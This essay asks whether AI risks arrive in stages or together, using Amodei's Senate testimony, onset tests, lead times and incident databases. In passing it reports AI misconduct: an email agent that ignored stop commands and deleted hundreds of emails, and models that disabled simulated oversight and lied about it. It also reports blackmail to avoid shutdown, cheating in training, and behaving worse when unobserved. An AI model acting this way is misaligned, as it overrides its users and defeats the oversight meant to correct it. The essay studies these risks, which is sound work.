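# Whether AI risks arrive in order or together, and what that means for money, law and research

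## The three-stage picture and what counts as a risk arriving

Public debate often presents the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as becoming serious one after another. Bias, where systems treat people unfairly, comes first, followed by misuse, where people use AI to hurt others, and then loss of control, where AI systems slip out of human control. This view is called the staged framing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks into three buckets along these lines before the US Senate in 2023. Anyone who accepts the framing has a reason to spend this year's money on discrimination and leave runaway systems to a later budget, so it matters whether the framing is true, and in what sense.

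An AI system is biased when it treats people unfairly or unequally, as in hiring, policing or lending. A common example is software that learns from a firm's past hiring decisions and so ranks job applicants lower if they come from groups the firm seldom hired. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) lists the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa selection among the high-profile incidents that drove changes in AI policy.

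Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. For example, a scammer uses AI to copy a man's voice, calls his grandmother, and says he is in trouble and needs money at once, so she wires it. Americans reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress scams" in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. By her own account, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It started deleting emails anyway,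 and continued after she typed "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", using the software's name. Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, quotes her as saying that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". The inbox was so big that the software had condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and her instruction was lost. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

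The definition deliberately takes in cases this small as well as catastrophic ones. Other writers draw it much tighter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, keep the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their report came out in the same month as Yue's mishap, and it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. Both things can be true: loss of control had happened in the wide sense and not in the narrow one. (The judgement also has a date on it. It rests on evidence from before December 2025, and by the report's own figures the length of task that agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019.)

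### Four tests of onset

The onset of a risk is the date on which it counts as having arrived, by a stated test. People who argue about whether some risk is "already here" often have different tests in mind. Four of them matter:

1. Laboratory precursor: researchers get the harmful behaviour, or a harmless piece of it, out of a system in a controlled setting.
2. First real incident: the harm happens to somebody outside the laboratory.
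3. Routine harm at scale: the harm happens so often that it shows up in national statistics.
4. Failure to rule out catastrophe: the people who test a system can no longer say with confidence that it could not contribute to a disaster.

An official vocabulary partly matches this list. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which AI leads to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. A death makes an incident serious, and a serious incident becomes a disaster when it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. These terms grade single events by severity, whereas a test of onset dates a whole class of risk. A laboratory precursor and a failure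 to rule out catastrophe are both hazards in the OECD's terms, since nobody has suffered harm yet. Routine harm has only a loose counterpart in the paper's remark that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

AI-enabled fraud has clearly reached routine harm. The FBI's figure for losses reported in 2025 is $893 million, and the SecureWorld headline that cites it adds that the real toll is probably far higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the total cost of cyber-enabled crime to Americans that year as $21 billion, so the AI share of reported losses was about 4%.

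With weapons, by contrast, the tests can give very different results. In 2022, researchers changed one part of the scoring in an AI drug-design model so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised any of them. The exercise was only a laboratory precursor, because it showed how easily someone could redirect the tool but left the toxicity of the new molecules as a prediction.

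Three years later, in May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic described the step as erring on the side of caution, and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that the model fell short of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

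So AI help with weapons passed the laboratory test in 2022 and the rule-out test in 2025. The comparison is a little loose, because the earlier system was a specialised chemistry tool and the later ones were general-purpose AI models, but it shows two awkward features of the rule-out test. First, developers acted on test results without waiting for an attack, so a risk can pass the last test on the list before the two in the middle. Second, the onset is provisional, since better evidence could cancel it.

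The date can arrive because the model has become more capable or because the measurement has become worse. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a certain threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which weakens the tests. A failure to rule something out therefore partly reflects the limits of the testing.

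For loss of control, too, people who agree on the facts can give arrival dates years apart, depending on which test they use. Laboratory precursors exist. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The incident with Yue's inbox counts as a real one in the wide sense, though it may not be the first. Some experts find a catastrophic loss of control implausible, while others think human extinction is a real possibility.

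### Strict sequence, staggered onset and overlap

Even with agreed onsets, "bias first, then misuse, then loss of control" can describe quite different histories. Invented dates make the difference plain.

- Strict sequence: one risk has ended or faded before the next begins. Bias begins in year 1 and is over by year 5, when misuse begins. Misuse is over by year 10, when loss of control begins.
- Staggered onset: risks begin at different dates but the earlier ones continue. Bias begins in year 1. Misuse joins it in year 5, and loss of control joins them both in year 10.
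- Overlap: two or more risks are active, or need work, in the same period. From year 5 to year 10, bias and misuse are both doing harm, and engineers may already be building defences against loss of control.

Strict sequence and staggered onset have the same starting dates and differ only in when risks end. The fact that biased software made the news years before AI agents did therefore doesn't favor either one. Evidence about endings could, and there the case for strict sequence is poor. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to calling bias and inequality "near term" because these problems will be around for the foreseeable future. They also object to calling the control problem "long term" because concrete forms of it may do significant harm within a decade, "if not already".

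Stix and Maas expect many effects now considered near-term, such as surveillance and job automation, to scale up and become more disruptive as AI improves. They add that problems left unaddressed now can make a society more vulnerable to advanced AI later, by making it more turbulent or by locking in unhelpful ways of thinking about the technology. These claims rest more on argument than on measurement. If they are right, money spent on an early risk also provides some protection against a later one, a benefit that funders overlook if they budget for each stage separately.

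A report can stop covering a risk without that stage of risk having ended. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, but the 2026 edition dropped it to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain the change as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, without suggesting that bias has gone away.

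### Lead time

Lead time is how long before a risk's onset work must begin for a defence to be ready. The arithmetic is a subtraction:

latest start = onset − lead time

Suppose misuse will arrive in year 5 and the defence takes one year to build, while loss of control will arrive in year 10 and the defence takes eight. Work on misuse must start by year 4, and work on loss of control by year 2. Even when risks arrive strictly one after another, the later one may need work first.

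Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a small, real case of early preparation. Anthropic began putting stronger weapons safeguards in place when the model it had on the market, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected that models due soon might. The safeguards were ready when Claude Opus 4 came out. A company that started only when its tests came back unclear would have had to delay the release or ship without the safeguards.

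Lead times are presumably longer for laws and institutions. Stix and Maas describe a closing window of opportunity, in which a young policy field is flexible at first but becomes harder to change as framings and interests become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, though the risk's likelihood, nature and timing remain uncertain. That uncertainty makes it harder to calculate when work must start. If the onset could fall anywhere between year 10 and year 20, a defence that takes eight years to build is certain to be ready in time only if work starts by year 2, and in most of the possible futures that start will turn out to have been earlier than necessary.

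Acting early also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Early work may also be useless if future AI differs too much from today's. Stix and Maas doubt that many scholars hold this worry deeply, since current research and policy may stay relevant for longer than the sceptics assume. They had no survey to rely on, and they describe their map of the disagreements as an indicative sketch. How much early work remains useful probably varies from one defence to another.

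### The older split between near-term and long-term

The staged framing seems to descend from an older division among researchers. By the late 2010s, people who studied the social effects of AI were dividing, or being divided by others, into a near-term and a long-term group. The near-term group worked on privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. The long-term group worried about systems at least as capable as humans. In 2018 the researcher Seth Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". The dispute intensified in March 2023, when an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. As Bristow and colleagues recount, the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but also drew sharp criticism from other researchers, who thought it focused on speculative risks and neglected harm the industry was already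 doing. The staged framing puts misuse in the middle and turns this dispute about priorities into a timetable, which seems to give each side's concerns their own period.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared writers' definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and found that they did not match, sometimes even within a single text. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues mostly by technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the two labels combine four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. The last column of the table lists cases that the labels handle badly.

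| Dimension | What it asks | A case that does not fit the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the concern involve current AI or much more advanced AI? | Yue lost control of an agent that was already in ordinary use |
| Impacts | Are the effects immediate or far in the future? | Today's biased algorithms could make inequality worse for generations |
| Certainty | Is the problem well understood or speculative? | Voice-cloning fraud is well documented and AI help with weapons is not, yet both are misuse |
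| Extremity | Does the concern cover harms of every size, or mainly the largest? | Loss of control runs from deleted email to human extinction |

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two readings of what "near" and "long" might mean. They treat certainty and extremity as motives, since some researchers prefer problems they can study now and others prefer the problems with the most at stake. These motives conflict because the largest harms are often the most speculative, and they suggest this conflict may be a central cause of the divide. Values also matter, since a researcher who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness regardless of the forecasts.

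People argue past one another when they bundle these things. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement is about how important the problem is and how much anyone can do about it today. In terms of onset and lead time, Etzioni was disputing when harm would occur, while Bostrom's argument was about when to start work.

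The bundle also hides whatever falls between its two ends. Prunkl and Whittlestone were especially concerned about the lasting effects of present-day systems, which belong to neither camp's usual list. A three-stage picture fills the gap in the middle of the calendar, but it still ties each risk to a single date, a single level of capability and a single degree of severity. (Several rival classifications avoid this by sorting risks on some other principle.)

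AI ethics and AI safety remain separate research communities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of their papers. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) appear only in the safety papers. Only the ethics papers discuss intersectional fairness or participatory methods, which give affected people a say in design. But the safety vocabulary also includes technical bugs and errors on unfamiliar data, which are problems in existing systems, so the two fields are not divided simply by whether they study present or future risks.

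### The case for staging

The best defence of the staged framing is that AI systems became able to do harm in roughly the order it gives. A very simple program can rank job applicants unfairly, but copying a relative's voice well enough to fool someone takes a good generative model. Loss of control in the narrow sense demands much more. Bengio and colleagues say it would take a combination of abilities to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. They add that a system would also need a propensity to use these abilities harmfully and a deployment that gave it the chance. For severe harm, the order therefore has a real basis in what the technology can do. But this supports only the claim that the risks begin at different times. Earlier risks can continue after later ones begin, because a more capable model does not make the older, cruder ones any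 fairer.

Attention, money and trained people are also limited. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "distraction argument" that a focus on improbable catastrophes draws all three away from harm that is happening now, much of it to marginalised groups. On this argument, the result is "deferred justice", in which fairness waits until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records a related argument from two speakers. They reason that existential risk should not dominate current priorities because advanced AI is far off, while severe threats and ethical problems are already here. This is hard to dismiss as a reason to give present harms a large share of the budget. But it justifies giving later risks nothing yet only if their lead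 times are short and a pound or an hour spent on one risk is taken from another. Bristow and colleagues note that the two camps dispute how far resources are zero-sum.

There is also better evidence for present harms, and it is easier to design and check a remedy for something people can observe. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this point in 2015 by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. The comparison fits less well now that researchers have agents to study, with both laboratory results and real incidents such as deleted inboxes. The evidence is still uneven, though. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but have to rely on modelling, controlled experiments and theory for risks from future capabilities. However, they draw the opposite conclusion from Ng's and concentrate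 on emerging risks because scientists understand those least.

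## Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and its timetable

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He gave dates for some of the stages in which he expected AI risks to arrive, so his version of the staged view can be checked.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, measured the power of an AI system roughly as the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 400 times over two years. Because of this pace, Amodei concluded that Congress should write policy for the systems that would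 exist in two or three years, and he sorted the risks by when he expected them.

### The three buckets

Amodei described the short-term risks as already present or imminent, and listed privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, and misinformation or propaganda. He expected medium-term risks in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with it, above all through biology. He thought the same skills could also change the balance of power between nations. The long-term risks, which he did not date, depended on autonomy. Most systems in 2023 only conversed with users, but he expected them to gain the ability to act in the world and so become harder to control, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

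The buckets match bias, misuse and loss of control only loosely. Propaganda is a kind of misuse, yet it is in the short-term bucket with bias, and the long-term bucket includes both the misuse of highly autonomous systems and their escape from control. Amodei noted that some concerns, such as the effect of AI on employment, "don't fit neatly in one bucket" and would probably take a different form in each period. He also never suggested that an earlier risk would end when a later one began. He predicted only that the risks would start at different times, so evidence that bias persists does not count against his timetable.

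The medium-term date rested largely on one study. Anthropic spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether language models could supply the steps missing from search engines and textbooks for making a biological weapon. The models could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this result and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing, so readers of the testimony cannot tell how quickly the models were improving at this task.

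### From dates to priorities

Amodei wanted new models to pass a battery of safety tests before release, with priority given to the medium-term risks in his timetable. He said that these national security risks, such as the misuse of biology, should have "top priority in testing" because of their mix of imminence and severity. Bias was more imminent and loss of control potentially more severe, but large-scale misuse was both fairly imminent and severe. The same tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, and could measure the capacity of autonomous systems to escape control, as a start on the risks of future systems.

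That rule leaves out lead time. A severe but distant risk scores low on imminence, even if the defence against it would take many years to build.

Amodei told legislators he thought the distant risks were too abstract to tackle head-on through policy, and that it might be better to prepare for them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". His own company, Anthropic, was already working on the long-term risks directly. It had built evaluations for their precursors and was working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

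Bengio gave the senators a similar order of risks but drew a different conclusion from it. His list in the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), runs from immediate risks such as discrimination, through growing ones such as disinformation, to the future loss of control of superhuman AI. He thought human-level AI might be anything from a few years to decades away, and the short end of that range, about five years, worried him because society would need longer to prepare. He therefore asked for urgent work, preferably within months, including research in several highly secure laboratories on countermeasures against rogue AI. Bengio and Amodei largely agreed about the order of the risks, but differed over whether governments could usefully prepare directly for loss of control before its form was clear.

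It was also easy to repeat the dates as more precise than Amodei had made them. His written testimony gave a range of two to three years for the worst biological dangers. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had put the timeline at two years, and that it might be shorter.

### How far practice carries over

Later work gives the practice argument mixed support. The strongest example in its favour is constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles. In 2023 Anthropic was using it to reduce bias, improve accuracy and protect privacy, and to make models less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, lists the same method first among the defences against autonomous systems that go wrong. But the content of the principles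 has changed. Anthropic's recent constitution describes values and a character and explains the reasons for them, where an older approach might have listed things to do and not do. The company expects this to work better in unforeseen situations.

Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to bring out bad behaviour, for both short-term and longer-term risks. Anthropic used it in 2023 against a wide range of short-term harms and then for the biology study. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) finds that the frameworks OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for their most serious risks also emphasise evaluations and red-teaming. DeepMind's framework includes checks for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, which is a loss-of-control concern.

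Classifiers, separate programs that check a model's output and block certain content, carry over less well from one risk to another. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run one that detects material on biological weapons, which for some models costs close to 5% of the expense of running them. It can work because the forbidden content has a recognisable subject. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email produced no such content, since each deletion was an ordinary command. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that filtering inputs is not enough to prevent failures in agents that use tools and keep a memory. These agents can misuse the tools, become unstable over long tasks, or act on false entries that an attacker has planted in the memory.

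Evaluations carry over as long as they measure what a model can do. They are less reliable when they measure how it will behave, because the model may recognise the test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it took the situation to be real, it behaved worse. Auditors checking hiring software for bias do not usually face this problem, because the software ranks applicants the same way whether or not it is being audited. Interpretability is one response, and it needed its own research programme.

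Some training failures also seem specific to loss of control. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told a model not to cheat on its tasks but trained it in settings where cheating was possible. The model cheated, then began behaving destructively in other ways. Amodei attributes this to the model coming to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers fixed the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the training settings. Work on biased lending or bioweapons seems unlikely to have led to that fix.

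We learn nothing about controlling AI from several good defences against biological misuse, such as vaccines, air purification, protective equipment and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. (Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.) These defences may be excellent things to fund, but a budget should not also count them as practice for controlling AI later.

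The practice argument is strongest for institutions, which is how Amodei framed it. A government that has learned to run third-party tests and collect incident reports can apply them to a new risk fairly quickly. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a reason for caution about writing detailed rules early. He warns that under a fixed list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are left out. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary policy. The warning supports a modest start, such as the transparency laws Anthropic backed in 2025. It also weakens the practice argument, because practicing on the risks that people happened to foresee may teach the wrong skills.

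How a company handles present risks can be evidence of how responsibly it is likely to handle future ones, a point the 2023 testimony did not mention. Amodei writes that some AI companies have been negligent about the sexualisation of children in today's models, which makes him doubt they will deal properly with autonomy risks in future models.

### The timetable against December 2026

The short-term category only has to meet the test of a first real incident, and it had done so before the hearing. The British visa algorithm is a case of bias. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses about voice-cloning scams, which by 2025 had also met the test of routine harm. It is harder to judge whether bias meets that second test, because a person whom an algorithm turns down for a job seldom knows it and has no loss to report to the FBI.

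Amodei's medium-term window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. If his forecast is judged by whether catastrophe could still be ruled out, it came true slightly before the window opened, because Anthropic switched on its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, 22 months after he spoke. He has since written that the company's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. By January 2026 he thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology degree through the whole process of making such a weapon. That is close to his 2023 forecast that they would "fill in all the missing pieces", though he was still hedging about whether they had reached that point.

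No real biological incident involving AI had occurred when Amodei wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He noted that attackers had used language models, but not for biology, and he still put biological risks among those that "may soon follow". The absence of an attack does not refute his 2023 forecast, because it was about what models could do without safeguards, and developers added safeguards. This also makes the forecast hard to falsify. Most of the measurements come from his own company, although other developers strengthened their safeguards in the same year for the same reason.

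AI misuse caused real harm through cyberattacks before it did through biology. In 2023 Amodei had named cyberattacks among the domains where he feared large-scale misuse, but biology was his special concern. By January 2026 people had carried out AI-led cyberattacks at scale, including for state espionage. He still gave biology more space because biological attacks could kill far more people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity. He ranked the risks by severity, so the earlier arrival of cyberattacks does not show that his ranking was wrong.

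Amodei gave no date for the long-term risks, but he did call them "distant". If laboratory evidence counts, they had arrived by January 2026 at the latest. He describes experiments in which Claude, after learning that it faced shutdown, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other leading developers often did the same. If the test is a first real incident, loss of control in the wide sense had arrived by February 2026, with the incident involving Yue's inbox. That was 31 months after the hearing, within the period Amodei gave for the medium-term risks. Agents exceeded their instructions in other cases later that year. No known case meets the narrow definition of loss of control.

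The timetable held up well on its one explicit date but less well on the spacing between risks. Small failures of control appeared in the same year as the biological risks that were meant to give legislators practice in handling them, so legislators had little time to prepare.

### Five risks in the same few years

Anthropic had begun to present the risks together before then. In June 2025, the company's Jack Clark told the House of Representatives that people could misuse AI systems and that the systems could act in ways their creators did not intend, and said that "we must confront both risks" (Clark 2025).

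The buckets are gone from *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published on 26 January 2026. In Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged it more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. The change in structure matters more here than either. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who work much faster than humans. A national security adviser would have five worries about it:

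1. Autonomy: the country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. Misuse for destruction: terrorists might hire some of the geniuses.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a company might own the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
5. Indirect effects: the world might change too fast to remain stable.

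The same level of capability produces all five risks, which do not include bias, so they arrive more or less together, and Amodei writes of "the need to deal with all of them at once". He thought AI of this kind could be one or two years away, or considerably further. The essay discusses autonomy first, then turns to misuse by supposing that someone has solved the autonomy problem, but this order organises the argument and does not forecast dates. Employment, which was hard to place in the 2023 timetable, now has its own heading, and Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

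The essay also describes how work on one risk can make another worse, a difficulty the practice argument left out. If democracies build AI slowly and carefully, autocracies may overtake them. If governments overreact to the threat of AI-assisted terrorism, they may create a surveillance state. A planner who assumes that early work always helps with later risks will miss these tradeoffs.

Later in 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to staggered onset, with much shorter gaps between risks. Amodei treats cyber risks as already here, because of what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could do, and thinks biological risks may come soon, with serious autonomy risks not far behind. He still wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four things together: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other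 three. In 2023 he said tests "could" measure loss of control, but under the new proposal they would have to. The list omits bias, which the earlier tests could also have covered, and the government could block a model only over the four listed risks.

### A ladder of autonomy

A few months after the hearing, Google DeepMind researchers published another staged scheme, based on how people use AI instead of on dates. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It compares systems with people who have the relevant skill: a "Competent" system matches at least the median, an "Expert" one the top tenth and an "Exceptional" one the top hundredth. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.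 A separate scale covers how much of the work people hand over to AI, with examples of the risks each step introduces.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The human does everything | None | Those of the status quo |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
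| 2. Consultant | The AI takes a substantial role when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the human guides it | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in the sense that humans are exceptional |
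| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The table lists misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend, only at the highest level. In the surrounding text, Morris and colleagues similarly write that risks below the Expert level probably come more from what people do with AI, and that extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the top two levels of capability. They mostly describe risks being added, but predict that one will fade because they expect Expert systems to make fewer plain mistakes than earlier ones. The table does not mention bias.

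The paper's example for level 5, the top level, is an autonomous personal assistant, which a September 2025 revision still marks as "not yet unlocked". Five months later Yue had one working on her email. Hers may not qualify under the paper's definition, because a level 5 agent acts in line with people's wishes without constant oversight and can tell when to consult them. But the weakness of using the levels as a timetable is that people can hand over a task before the system is fit for it, so the risk can arrive before the capability that the table pairs with it. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the systems of about 2024 reached only the Emerging grade.

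Morris and colleagues did stress that capability makes a level of autonomy possible but doesn't settle whether people should use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of capability. Its five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites "Levels of AGI" but adopts the newer scale. If autonomy is a choice, then when loss of control begins is partly a choice too, and a company can postpone it for a given model by giving that model less autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

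Evidence on agents also fits badly with the idea that each stage of AI development has its own risks. An international review, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), noted that the agents of 2023 scored low on complex, economically useful tasks, but predicted that better agents would increase both accidents and malicious use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) examines the risks value by value and finds that threats to privacy and security, the spread of false information and loss of control all grow as people give agents more autonomy. Unfairness can also persist at the highest level of autonomy, because an agent can inherit it from the underlying model.

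## The record of AI incidents

If AI risks came in strict sequence, reports of bias would decline as reports of misuse grew, and reports of misuse would decline once people began to lose control of AI systems. The public record of AI incidents is the place to check for these declines, but it consists mostly of news stories, so it depends on what journalists noticed as well as on what happened.

### How the databases count

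The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 as a collection of harms and near-harms from AI. People submit news coverage, and all the stories about one event go into a single numbered entry (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

Those totals are less certain than they appear. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, according to TechRound. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that figures for past years also keep changing, because new entries can describe old events.

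The database has no comprehensive structure, which makes trends hard to see. The MIT AI Incident Tracker is meant to provide one. A large language model processes the reports on each incident and assigns the incident to one of seven risk domains. It also classifies whether a human or the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release, and rates its severity in 13 categories of harm. According to MIT, the model's classifications match the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Booth wrote in January 2026 that the approach had not yet been fully validated, and MIT advises treating the trends as indicative.

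The tracker's charts are interactive and change as entries are added. The AI Incident Database's *MIT*, a guide to the classification, gives fixed totals that predate the 2026 entries. These totals cover 988 incidents from all years combined.

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
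| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The two remaining domains (human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm) | 40 | 4% |

These domains don't fit the three stages well, so the subdomains are more useful. The subdomain "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" accounts for 115 of the 219 incidents in its domain, or 12% of the whole record. The other 104 include toxic content, which is a different problem, and systems that work less well for some groups, which is a form of bias, so the number of bias incidents is between 115 and 219.

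Among the misuse incidents, 193 involved fraud or targeted manipulation, 84 involved disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, and six involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. In the system-safety domain, 253 of the 261 incidents happened because systems were not capable or robust enough, so at most eight could have involved an AI system pursuing its own goals.

### Falling shares and rising numbers

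MIT reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. The share due to unreliable systems fell. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

The number of incidents of one type can rise while their share of the total falls, because other types grow faster. There were 233 recorded incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If 28 of the 2024 incidents were discrimination cases, matching the 12% share in the older classification, and 36 of the 2025 incidents were, the number of cases would have risen by 29% while their share fell from 12% to 10%. With the same totals and 2024 count, any 2025 count from 29 to 43 would give a higher number and a lower share.

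Booth, using the MIT tool, found that reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. This is the best evidence in any of the databases that AI risks arrive in strict sequence. However, Booth's overall total for 2025 covered only ten months, and if the discrimination figure did too, part of its drop is due to the two missing months. Late entries could shrink the drop further. Even a real decrease in reports over a single year would not show that the risk had ended.

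The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which includes hazards as well as incidents, counts far more events than the AI Incident Database. It uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives the monitor's count as 435 for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Both counts have been rising, but the tenfold gap suggests that neither is close to measuring how much harm AI does.

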